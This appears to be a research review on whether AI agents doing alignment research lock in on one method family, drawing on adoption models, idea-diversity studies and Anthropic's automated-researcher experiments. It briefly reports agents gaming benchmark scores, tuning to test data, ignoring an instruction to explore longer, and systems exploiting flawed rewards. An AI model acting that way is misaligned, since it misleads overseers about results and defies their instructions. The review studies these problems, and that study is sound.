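If a laboratory runs 300 agents that post their code and results on one forum, the forum raises $r$ and $s$ in Arthur's model, because every agent can reuse what any other has built. In the example with two types, if each past adoption adds 1 instead of 0.5, a lead of 3 settles the outcome.

A single forum also puts all the agents in the same race, which has a 50% chance of ending with everyone on A if it starts level. If five groups of agents had separate forums, each would have its own race, and the chance of all five ending on A would be about 3%. But separate forums work only if the groups contain agents with different preferences. Five groups of identical agents with identical tools would all choose the same method on the first day. The laboratory would have to give them different tools or instructions to get variety.

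In Zollman's terms, agents on one forum are a fully connected group. Rosenstock and colleagues' results suggest that 300 agents running many experiments would usually find the better of two methods quickly, and that splitting them up would mostly waste time. Researchers have since removed the shared forum from a group of alignment agents, and that experiment is better evidence than any of these models.

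There are two reasons to be less confident about the large group. First, a new method family may start with very few results, especially if each requires a long training run, and the available scores may be too noisy to distinguish it from the old one. Chanin's audit found this sort of noise even between variants of the same SAE architecture. Second, the scientists in Zollman's model make independent errors, which cancel out as the group grows, but copies of one agent that trust the same flawed benchmark all make the same error. Three hundred copies would agree faster and more confidently than ten but would be just as wrong, and splitting them into separate forums would not correct the shared error.

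What the agents post also matters. Zollman's scientists share their data, but agents might share only conclusions, such as "this approach doesn't work". Zollman's review illustrates the danger with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns privately drawing three marbles and announcing which colour they think is more common. Suppose three people have announced "red", and you then draw two blue marbles and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two red marbles, which cancels out or outweighs your evidence. The third person would probably have said "red" whatever they drew, so you learn almost nothing from their announcement. You say "red" too, and so does everyone after you. The group can end up wrong even when all the marbles it drew, taken together, favoured the right answer. Agents that posted their raw results would avoid this particular problem.

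A laboratory can also order some agents to explore. If 20 of the 300 must keep working on the less promising method, the laboratory will keep getting results for it.

### An example of switching

Neither Arthur nor Zollman includes the time it takes to build a replacement, which is where automation might help most. In an example with invented numbers, a laboratory has 20 weeks, and one unit of output is what its existing pipeline now produces in a week. Staying with that pipeline yields 20 units.

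The laboratory could instead stop the pipeline and build a replacement. There is a 0.2 chance that the replacement triples output. If it fails, work returns to the old pipeline. After the building is done, expected output per week is therefore $0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.4$. If building takes $B$ weeks, the expected total is

$$1.4 \times (20 - B)$$

With 12 weeks of building, the total is 11.2, much worse than staying. If automation makes all of the building ten times faster, building takes 1.2 weeks and the total is 26.3. But perhaps only half of the building speeds up, because the rest is work like waiting for approval or agreeing on how to judge the new method. Building then takes 6.6 weeks and the total is 18.8, again worse than staying.

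Now suppose the laboratory first prepares the old pipeline, doubling its output to 2 a week, while a successful replacement still produces 3. The expected output per week after building is $0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.2$.

| Choice | Original pipeline | Pipeline doubled by preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 20 | 40 |
| Switch, 12 weeks of building | 11.2 | 17.6 |
| Switch, 6.6 weeks of building | 18.8 | 29.5 |
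| Switch, 1.2 weeks of building | 26.3 | 41.4 |
| Use 10% of the automated labour to build for 12 weeks | 22.0 | 39.2 |

Automation makes switching faster, but preparation increases what the laboratory gives up by switching. Switching from the original pipeline is worthwhile if building the replacement takes less than 5.7 weeks. If preparation has doubled the pipeline's output, that limit falls to 1.8 weeks, and even the fastest switch beats staying by only 3%, down from 32%. If preparation tripled the original output, no switch would be worthwhile, however fast, because a successful replacement would be no better than the existing pipeline.

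Preparation still helps a lot in this example. It raises the best available total from 26.3 to 41.4, and a laboratory that stays with its doubled pipeline gets 40. If switching would take 6.6 weeks, staying is the better choice over this period, though it may not be over a longer one. With 12 weeks of building, switching from the original pipeline is worthwhile if the laboratory has more than 42 weeks, while switching from the doubled pipeline requires more than 132 weeks, or about two and a half years. Hobbhahn's guess for the length of the critical period, between three months and three years, includes both figures, so a laboratory cannot use it to decide whether to switch.

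The last row of the table is a side bet, in which a tenth of the automated labour builds the replacement while the old pipeline keeps running at 90%. That tenth builds as fast as the whole team did before automation, so the replacement takes 12 weeks. The side bet gives 22.0 with the original pipeline, against 20 for staying, and 39.2 with the doubled pipeline, against 40. If the replacement fails, the side bet loses exactly as much output as the 1.2-week switch. It does worse in the table only because a successful replacement starts work later. A side bet looks better when much of the building consists of waiting, because the old pipeline can keep running in the meantime.

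The doubled column applies to a laboratory that built method-bound tools, which help only the old pipeline. If the same effort had gone into method-neutral tools that doubled the output of either method, staying would still give 40, but the 1.2-week switch would give 52.6. The results also depend on the chance of success. With the original pipeline and a chance of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the 1.2-week switch gives 20.7, which is barely worth the disruption.

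### What the models leave out

In practice, the laboratory would have to guess the chance that the replacement works, and people who have spent two years on the old pipeline may underestimate it. A failure is also usually not obvious on the day the replacement is finished, so somebody has to decide whether to work on it for another month or drop it.

Arthur's and Zollman's models and the switching example also start with two known options. They can describe a laboratory that passes over a rival method, but not one where nobody thinks of the rival. The landscape models come closer because they contain undiscovered peaks, but the modeller still specifies the whole landscape in advance.

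The biggest limitation of these models is that they judge the old and new methods by one score. Arthur's adopters compare payoffs on a single scale, Zollman's scientists count the same kind of success for both methods, and the switching example measures everything in weeks of the old pipeline's output. A single score is reasonable for tuning a method, and often for moving to another method family, but it fails when the new approach changes what people are trying to measure. A laboratory that insisted on a SAEBench number for attribution-based parameter decomposition might enter zero and then conclude from the formula that it should keep the old method.

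The old pipeline's output can be misleading in the same way. Suppose an RLHF pipeline doubles the rate at which a model's answers win human approval, but on hard tasks the gain comes from answers that are more persuasive and no more correct. The table would still show 40 weeks of output if the laboratory stays with the old pipeline, though much of that output might be worth nothing for alignment.

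## How AI tools and agents affect the range of ideas in science at large

Arthur's and Zollman's models can't show whether groups that use AI actually settle on one method too early. Most of the relevant measurements come from outside alignment, from studies of what agents propose when asked for new ideas and of what scientists publish when they use AI. These studies mostly find a narrower range of ideas, but the comparisons behind that finding have some serious problems.

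### Ideas from the same five papers

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared 219,655 research ideas from AI agents with human papers. They took papers from the Semantic Scholar database and grouped those that cite the same earlier work, which produced 155 research areas in 12 fields, with topics such as pancreatic cancer and offshore wind power. In each run, an agent received the titles and abstracts of five related "seed papers" from one area and had to propose a new idea.

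They combined five agent frameworks with five language models. The simplest framework, zero-shot, asks the model once. The AI Scientist has the model criticise and revise its own idea, and ResearchAgent works in stages, using other model calls to score them. Agent Laboratory sets up a dialogue between a "postdoc" and a "PhD student", and Co-Scientist runs a tournament between competing hypotheses. All the prompts ask for novelty, some emphatically. Agent Laboratory's prompt, for example, asks for an idea "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

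To compare the results, Tang and Yang had a language model extract the research question and method from every idea and every human paper. An embedding model then turned each extract into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts about similar things get similar lists. After scaling each list $\mathbf{e}$ to length 1, they calculated the cosine distance between two texts $x$ and $y$:

$$d(x, y) = 1 - \mathbf{e}_x \cdot \mathbf{e}_y$$

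The value of $d$ is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The breadth of a set of ideas is the average of $d$ over all pairs from the same research area. If three ideas are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 apart, their breadth is 0.5. The distance of a single idea is $d$ between that idea and the average of its five seed papers. The human comparison for breadth is the seed papers, and for distance it is later papers that cite at least one of the seeds.

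| | Breadth | Distance from seed papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 0.599 | 0.410 |
| All AI ideas | 0.554 | 0.322 |
| Zero-shot | 0.546 | 0.265 |
| ResearchAgent | 0.570 | 0.313 |
| AI Scientist | 0.548 | 0.320 |
| Co-Scientist | 0.563 | 0.328 |
| Agent Laboratory | 0.541 | 0.382 |

The AI ideas were 7.5% less broad than the human papers and stayed about a fifth closer to their starting point. They stayed closer in all 12 fields and were less broad in every field except mathematics, where they were very slightly broader.

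Tang and Yang also had a language model judge whether each idea's question or method was missing from its five seed papers. Only 10.5% of ideas had a new question, while 90.4% had a new method. In one example, the seed papers dealt with neural networks that learn from graphs (data about connected items) and the difficulty of relating distant items. All five frameworks kept that problem. Their proposals, with names like PolyWalker, PolyWalk-LR and PolyDiff-GNN, mostly recombined two techniques from the seed papers, random walks and polynomial layers.

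A "new method" in this count can be anything from a different layer to a different method family, so the 90.4% figure doesn't mean that agents often leave a method family. The 10.5% of ideas labelled as having a new question looks more worrying, since a harness already makes the question the hardest thing to change, but there is no matching figure for human papers, most of which probably also take their question from earlier work. The labels are also unreliable. When three language models judged the same ideas, they disagreed about the question in 26% of cases, more than twice the share labelled as having a new one.

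Mixing agents makes their ideas somewhat more varied. Two ideas from different frameworks were 0.572 apart on average, and two from different language models were 0.570 apart, compared with 0.554 for two from the same framework. If these results carried over, a laboratory that ran its agents on different frameworks or models would close perhaps 40% of the gap to human papers.

These results may not hold for stronger models, because four of the five models tested had only 8 to 35 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest systems are thought to have. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had the least breadth of any model (0.518, against 0.585 for the matching human papers) and stayed closest to its seed papers (0.289 against 0.411). But it did best on a measure of likely impact, with ideas about level with later human papers. There is therefore no sign here that a stronger model explores more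 widely, though budget limits restricted GPT-5.4 to 2,400 runs, all with seed papers from 2022.

The impact measure deserves little weight. It scores an idea by the citations of the 20 most similar human papers, and when Tang and Yang tested it on human papers, its correlation with a paper's own citations was only 0.155. The AI ideas scored 0.387 overall and later human papers scored 0.492, but the overall AI score is lower than the score of each of the five frameworks, which is hard to explain. On a second measure, AI ideas covered 28.5% of the most common keywords in the following year's papers, and human ideas covered 36.5%. A low score on this second measure is ambiguous, because an agent would also get one by proposing something nobody else was about to work on.

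### How far to trust these distances

Distance between embeddings is a rough proxy for novelty. A proposal to run an ordinary SAE on a protein model might be embedded far from the SAE literature because it would contain many words about proteins. A proposal to stop assuming that activations decompose into features at all would matter far more for lock-in, but it might be embedded in the middle of that literature.

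Published papers are also a selected sample to compare against. They come from thousands of teams with their own data, equipment and training, and they describe projects that changed as people worked on them. A fairer test would give the same scientists five abstracts and ask for a proposal, but nobody knows what they would write. The comparison of distance especially favors humans, because a later paper had to cite only one of the five seed papers, and might have cited it for a dataset while studying something else.

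The prompts also matter. Tang and Yang emphasise that every framework asks for novelty, but some also tell the agent to stay close to its starting point. ResearchAgent's prompt has the agent reread the main seed paper to make sure that it "remains the focal point" of the work, so an agent that followed this instruction perfectly would score badly on distance.

Agent Laboratory's ideas were the furthest from their seeds but also the most similar to each other. One line of its prompt may explain both results: agents in every field had to specify "what machine learning models to use and implement". A machine-learning plan for a question in forest governance will differ from most papers on forest governance and resemble other machine-learning plans. If this explanation is right, it is a small example of a harness imposing a family of methods on its agents, though the study was not designed to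 measure this.

Tang and Yang suggest that searching the literature helps agents move beyond their seeds, because zero-shot, the only framework without a search tool, stayed closest to them. That is plausible, but the frameworks with search also took many more steps, which could explain the difference. It is unclear whether Agent Laboratory searched at all. The main text lists it among the frameworks that could search, but the supplement describes it as working from the supplied papers and its own dialogue.

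The best-supported finding is that agents stay close to what they are given to read, even when told to be original. An alignment laboratory that gives its agents SAE papers can expect SAE ideas. It is much less certain whether people given the same papers and instructions would produce a wider range of ideas.

### Scientists who use AI tools

In the largest study of human scientists, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They excluded computer science and mathematics to study people who use AI rather than those who develop it. They used a language model to identify papers that used AI methods, based on titles and abstracts. Its classifications agreed well with those of human experts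 (F1 score of 0.875), and it found 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

Using AI seems to benefit individual scientists. Those who used it published 3.02 times more papers and received 4.84 times more citations each year than those who didn't, and they led their first project 1.37 years earlier. But collectively, their papers covered a narrower range of ideas. Hao and colleagues embedded each paper as a list of 768 numbers, repeatedly drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same discipline, and measured the distance from each sample's centre to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

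They also found that papers citing an AI paper cite one another 22% less than papers citing other work do, which suggests that many people are building on the same popular result without engaging with each other. Yet the papers that follow any single AI paper spread 3.46% wider than those that follow a non-AI paper. So the narrowing comes from so many AI papers starting in the same places, rather than from a lack of new directions in the work that follows them.

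The most useful finding for the lock-in argument comes from Hao and colleagues, who found that AI use followed the availability of data. It had almost no relationship with a topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding priority. This is roughly what one would expect if prepared materials attract work, as the lock-in argument claims. In alignment research, the data-rich areas are those with preference datasets and SAE benchmarks.

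The study is observational, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully identify the causal link. The advantages in productivity and citations remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but well-equipped, ambitious groups may still be more likely to take up AI, and would have published more than others even without it. The abstract also states that adopting AI "shrinks" the range of topics, but the study compares AI papers with other papers and doesn't follow a field before and after it adopted AI. Papers that share any specialised tool would probably be closer together in topic than a random sample. Papers that use electron microscopes surely are, but that doesn't mean electron microscopes narrowed science. Even if AI papers are much narrower than the rest, they could have added topics that nobody could study before.

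Most of the methods in the sample are also old by the standards of automated research. The most common were support vector machines, principal component analysis and convolutional networks, which scientists use to classify or predict from data they already have, not to propose research projects. Results for the period since 2023, when large language models came into wide use, are similar, but Hao and colleagues call that part of the analysis preliminary.

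Whether AI agents would also converge depends partly on why scientists do. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, a project web page, attributes the problem to local incentives that push scientists to optimise what they already know. Agents might escape it if career incentives are the main cause. But if scientists converge mainly because data-rich problems are easier to make progress on, agents that hill-climb on a benchmark would have an even stronger tendency to do the same.

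### Agents that run whole projects

An agent that starts a research project with an unoriginal idea could still reach an original result after a few surprising experiments. The best-known attempt to automate whole projects is the AI Scientist, which Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. It proposes ideas within a subfield that a person chooses, discards those too similar to existing papers, writes and runs the code, and produces a manuscript. The experiments go through four stages, and the best-performing version from each stage is the starting point for the next. This is a sensible way to get a working result, but an approach that performs poorly at first has little chance to recover.

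The team picked the most promising outputs by hand and submitted three manuscripts to a 2025 workshop on the limitations of deep learning. The workshop accepts about 70% of submissions. One manuscript scored above the average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. Yamada and colleagues list naive or underdeveloped ideas among the common failures, and write that it is unclear how far AI systems can produce ideas that resemble the great conceptual leaps in science. Tang and Yang's comparison, which tested only the system's idea-generation stage, found less breadth than in the average framework, although the system's own abstract describes its ideas as diverse.

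Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents much more freedom. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the input to a tabular-data model has drifted from the data the model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of model usage and additional money for graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

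The agents did all the engineering without help and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The personas agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It got some basic positive results from the first, ignored the other two, and stopped exploring after about five hours. The drift-detection agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, based on small tests. It had 110 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different approach. Instead it argued that no such detector could exist, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

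In both runs, AI reviewers kept rejecting the agents' drafts, often for the same reasons the human experts later did. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They left more than half of their model budget unspent.

Some of the coauthors call this "epistemic lock-in", while others blame a lack of creativity or poor judgement. The agents' behaviour seems closer to that of Zollman's scientists, who drop the better method after an unlucky run of results. Past investment didn't keep the agents from switching, since they had spent only a few hours, had money left, and could have started fresh copies that knew nothing of the failed attempts, though they rarely did. They gave up their ambitious ideas too easily and then became attached to the ideas that were left.

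It's also unclear how general the habit of committing early is. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the drift-detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. They report nearly all the same failures, but this agent spent most of its money trying different hypotheses and had too little left to develop one, which is almost the opposite mistake. This suggests that early commitment depends partly on the model and harness, and that managing the budget better might help with both problems. Telling the Opus agents to explore for longer did not help, because they acknowledged the rule and later ignored it.

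Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agent also had to produce a paper and had no way to report that it had made no progress, which may have encouraged the negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They plan further runs with stronger models, including Claude Opus 5, so these results are best read as a description of agents in mid-2026.

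### Surprising ideas from AI

In well-documented cases, AI has found things that experts had missed or ruled out. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour from the work of over 100 researchers, 16 of them newly documented. One algorithm proposed experiments in quantum optics that people first dismissed as impossible and later validated. Two of the collection's authors also worked on the AI Scientist. Hao and colleagues mention another example, a reinforcement-learning system that found new ways to multiply matrices.

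The most famous case is from the board game Go. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move so unconventional that some players thought the operator had made a mistake, and AlphaGo won the game. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself for 40 days. David Silver, who worked on both versions, recalls that it first rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some of them with its own, which top players now study. Optimising a fixed score therefore doesn't have to lock in established methods, even after a system has become very good at them.

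These cases show that AI can do more than recombine what people have written. They don't show how often this happens, because Dharna and colleagues chose them for being surprising. In many of the other cases in the collection, systems found loopholes in a badly specified reward. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation process produces both the breakthroughs and the exploits, so a laboratory can't easily encourage one without risking the other.

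In the surprising cases, the system also got more feedback than in the studies of narrowing. Tang and Yang's agents never learned whether an idea worked, while AlphaGo Zero tested its ideas millions of times under rules that leave no doubt about who won. An automated alignment researcher is somewhere in between, because it can run experiments, but perhaps only dozens of training runs per idea. Chanin's audit also suggests that the scores it gets are far less trustworthy than the result of a game of Go.

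## Experiments with AI agents that do alignment research

Two experiments from 2026 gave AI agents this sort of feedback on real alignment problems. In both, researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship programme had teams of Claude agents invent training methods, test them on small models, and build on the results. The researchers also recorded which family of methods each proposal belonged to, so these experiments are much more directly relevant to lock-in than the studies of other sciences.

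### Nine agents and a weak teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) gave teams of nine AI agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is how to train a strong model when the only supervisor is a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The models had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. A weak model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled the training examples, sometimes wrongly, and the agents had to find a way to train a strong model with 4 billion parameters without seeing the correct labels.

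The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the method} - \text{accuracy of the weak model}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{accuracy of the weak model}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels. For example, if the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and training on correct labels would get the strong model to 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

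Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The agents had some advantages, though. They worked for a total of 800 hours and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents partly tune their methods to the test data. This probably does not explain most of the gap, because the best method later did almost as well on maths problems that the agents had not worked on.

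Each agent had its own workspace, but all nine could read a shared forum and copy each other's code. Nobody prescribed a workflow. The most important comparison for lock-in is between two such teams, one directed and one undirected. Each agent in the directed team began with a different and deliberately vague suggestion. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, one suggestion was to use interpretability tools and another was to reweight the training data. The agents in the undirected team got no suggestions and quickly settled on similar ideas. Their team finished at almost three times the human baseline, or a little under 0.69, while the directed team reached 0.97.

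### Measuring how far the agents spread out

To track idea diversity, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven method families: self-training, ensembles, distillation, data filtering, confidence weighting, loss functions, unsupervised elicitation, curricula, model internals, evolutionary methods, and "other". At each step, they calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use:

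$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of active agents whose current idea belongs to family $i$. If nine agents work in nine different families, every $p_i$ is 1/9 and the entropy is $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits, the most that nine agents can have. If all nine work in one family, it is zero. Now suppose that seven agents work on self-training, one on distillation and one on curricula:

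$$H = \frac{7}{9}\log_2\frac{9}{7} + 2 \times \frac{1}{9}\log_2 9 = 0.282 + 0.704 \approx 0.99$$

Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of families. Since $2^{0.99}$ is about 2, this team is only as varied as one split evenly between two families, even though it uses three.

Entropy fell quickly in the undirected team as the agents crowded into a few families such as self-training, but it stayed high in the directed team. Some of this difference is automatic, because the directed agents had different starting points. It is more interesting that they stayed spread out for so long when they could see on the forum what was working for everyone else.

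It's less clear that variety caused the higher score. The suggestions came from people who know the field, and one of them may have pointed an agent at a good family. Separating the two explanations would require a third team in which all nine agents got the same good suggestion. Each condition also had only one team, so some of the difference could be luck, though the gap is large.

The vagueness seems to have helped. While developing the system, Wen and colleagues also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse. The pool leaned heavily towards a few families of ideas, again including self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. Agents that had committed to those ideas wasted compute on them after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have changed direction. Wen and colleagues didn't validate these observations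 at full scale.

The same notes describe a problem with choosing ideas purely by score. An evolutionary search, which picks and mutates ideas by their PGR, can keep a team diverse by favouring neglected families. But if a run fails because its gradients explode, the search may abandon the whole family. An agent that reads the training logs can find the cause, change a setting and repeat the run, and so avoid the mistake that Zollman's scientists make.

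### Unexpected ideas and a failed transfer

Wen and colleagues write that the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. They call one of the agents' ideas, Overlap Density, "alien". It selects training examples based on where they lie among the strong model's activations. An example scores well if its neighbours have the same label, if a simple classifier can predict its label from the activations, if it lies in a crowded region, and if the weak model was moderately unsure about it. Training the strong model on the top-scoring half gave a PGR of 0.75.

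Another idea, with a PGR of 0.93, starts by finding a direction in the strong model's activations that seems to separate better answers from worse ones, without using any labels. It then counts the weak model's labels more heavily where they agree with this direction. After a round of ordinary training, it tries small random changes to the strong model's weights and moves the weights towards the changes that make the model's choices confident and unaffected by the order of the two answers.

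These methods mostly use familiar components, but they differ greatly from self-training, and they show that agents can get good results from families of methods their supervisors would have skipped. They are still all ways to train on weak labels, and PGR was still the metric used to evaluate each one.

The agents' ideas also did not always work on other tasks. Wen and colleagues moved two of them from chat answers to maths and coding problems, retuning the settings but not changing the method. The best one reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, according to Anthropic. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which are much weaker on code.

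Wen and colleagues then tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. This method estimates how likely each weak label is to be correct, partly from the strong model's own predictions, and trains on the corrected labels. It improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. The model's predictions on production data were too uncertain to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited these predictions badly, because they only tried asking for a single-letter answer. Anthropic's summary describes EM Posterior as the agents' most effective method, but it had a PGR of 0.78, while another method scored 0.97 and may never have been tested on the production system.

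One failed transfer is weak evidence against a method. The opposite error, rejecting a method that would work on larger models because it fails on small ones, may matter more for lock-in because nobody would notice it. Directions that used reinforcement learning or in-context learning mostly failed on the small models, but Wen and colleagues think they might work on more capable ones. If so, testing on small models can eliminate a family of methods before anyone tries it on more capable models.

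### Ten alignment failures

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a larger experiment, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (discussed earlier under another version of its title). It covered ten alignment failures, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training), power seeking, deception and hallucination. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

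Before they started, four other Claude agents surveyed the literature and wrote up earlier methods as recipes. Each of the five researchers then repeated the same loop:

1. It read the survey and a leaderboard of everyone's scores, and searched the web.
2. It chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it, before there were any results to explain away.
3. Other Claude models checked the code against the rules and the paper.
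4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scored the trained model, and the result went onto the shared forum with the code.

The agents optimised three to five safety benchmarks at once. For each benchmark $b$, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

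The overall score was the geometric mean of these $n$ fractions, which is the $n$th root of their product. It favors methods that improve results on every benchmark. A method that closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks scores 0.43, compared with 0.63 under an ordinary average, and a method that leaves any benchmark at its baseline scores zero.

This is a reasonable defence against narrow tricks, but it penalizes new ideas. Suppose the first version of an unfamiliar method greatly improves results on two benchmarks and leaves the third unchanged. On the leaderboard, it looks the same as a method that improved none of the three. The agents could also see the separate benchmark results, so a careful agent might still pursue the method.

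Other parts of the harness limited what the agents could propose. They couldn't use answers from a stronger model as training data, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the target model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning was the main training method in only two of 1,601 proposals, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the training limit of one GPU for half an hour.

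Within these limits, the agents did well. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, with the lowest share for sycophancy and the highest for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. In both this study and the April one, some agents tried to game the score, and the researchers excluded the attempts they caught.

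### Convergence and switching

In the paper by Chen and colleagues, one training method accounted for at least 88% of the agents' proposals on seven of the ten failures, and for between 51% and 61% on the other three. They call this a "method monoculture", though the dominant method differed from one failure to the next. On sycophancy, 98% of proposals used self-distillation, which trains the model on its own better answers, for example by teaching it to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO.

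Chen and colleagues think the dominant literature on each failure drove this convergence. The sycophancy proposals, for instance, follow a 2023 paper on reducing sycophancy with synthetic data. This explanation is plausible because every agent read recipes from the standard papers before proposing anything, and Tang and Yang found that agents in other fields stay close to what they are given to read. But nobody varied the literature and counted which methods the agents then chose. The agents also had the same weights and copied from the same leaderboard, either of which could explain the convergence.

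Another possibility is that the agents converged on self-distillation because it was the best choice. Chen and colleagues have some evidence for this from extra runs on sycophancy with a restricted choice of training methods. The table shows the best score from each run:

| Permitted methods | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on unaltered public data | 6.0% |
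| Supervised fine-tuning plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning means training directly on example answers. Adding self-distillation made a big difference, and most of the remaining difference seems to have come from activation steering, which pushes the model's activations away from sycophancy. The agents used steering to produce better answers for the model to learn from.

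Self-distillation was much better than plain fine-tuning, but the runs don't show whether it was better than preference optimisation. The restricted runs banned preference optimisation, and in the unrestricted run only about four of the 216 proposals (2%) tried anything else. The results would look the same whether the agents had found the best family of methods or overlooked a better one.

People who know the same literature may converge too. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea shared a core mechanism, training the model to give its own honest answer regardless of pressure. Claude models also rated how surprising the ideas were, from 1 to 100. The human ideas scored 36 on sycophancy and 41 on power seeking, and the agents' winning methods scored 39 and 42. The comparison included only four human ideas on sycophancy and one on power seeking, and Claude may be a poor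 judge of surprise, but these scores give no reason to think that experienced researchers would have explored a much wider range of ideas.

The strongest evidence against lock-in comes from the agents' work on two failures, jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty (answering confidently without knowing). On both, the agents started mainly with supervised fine-tuning, then switched to preference optimisation around the middle of the run because it was scoring better. They switched even though they had already written dozens of supervised fine-tuning methods and had plenty of code to reuse.

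But this was about the easiest kind of switch possible, because the alternative was already well known, a trial took half an hour, and one number showed that it was better. Unlike the laboratory in the switching example, the agents had almost nothing to build first. The two cases also can't show how often the agents missed a better family on the other eight failures, since the agents could only find out that a family was better by trying it.

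Chen and colleagues also measured the entropy of the proposals across seven to ten method families for each failure. These families, taken from the literature on that failure, are finer than the broad training methods behind the figures of 95% and 98%, so a run can look like a monoculture on one measure and fairly varied on the other. They calculated entropy over a moving window of 41 proposals and divided it by the highest possible value. Averaged over the ten runs, the result stayed around 0.5, drifting down slightly. With eight families, 0.5 means 1.5 bits, or about as much variety as three equally common families. In most runs, the agents settled on a single mechanism partway through, but in those on privacy violation, hallucination and reward hacking, they kept exploring to the end.

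Chen and colleagues conclude from these curves that the breadth of exploration doesn't correlate with performance. The curves are weak evidence for this because they plot the best score so far, which can't fall regardless of diversity. Chen and colleagues also observe that the score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a run, while the search was "still diverse". But diversity was only slightly higher then than later, and almost any search makes its easiest gains first, so measuring the effect of diversity would require an experiment that varies it.

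### Attempts to change the search

Chen and colleagues ran several such experiments. In the largest, they collected 30 ideas from the 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the failures, and started one run from each idea. They told the agents to implement the idea faithfully, then improve it, and to abandon it only if a different mechanism clearly did better after a fair trial. These 30 runs did about as well as 30 runs where the agents chose their own direction. Both groups read the same literature survey, so, as Chen and colleagues point out, the experiment tests whether it matters who sets the direction, not whether human ideas are useful at all.

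The comparison in which the agents beat these researchers favored the agents. The researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

A second experiment is more like the directed team from April. On jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues ran seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five agents shared one, and seven in which each agent got a different one. The different ideas made the early search wider, with an entropy of 1.9 bits against 1.5 for the shared idea, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 proposals. In the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy of a window of eleven proposals when ten come from the same family. The unguided teams finished slightly ahead, but the scores of all three kinds were statistically indistinguishable.

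Chen and colleagues also tried demanding novelty. A Claude model with web search rated how surprising each proposal was, and agents could train only those that scored above 60. They could resubmit as often as they liked. This worked in the sense that the winning methods became more surprising, rising from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The effects on safety were odder:

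| | Gap closed without the judge | Gap closed with the judge | Safety audit with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 23% | 34% | Worse |
| Power seeking | 41% | 41% | Much better |

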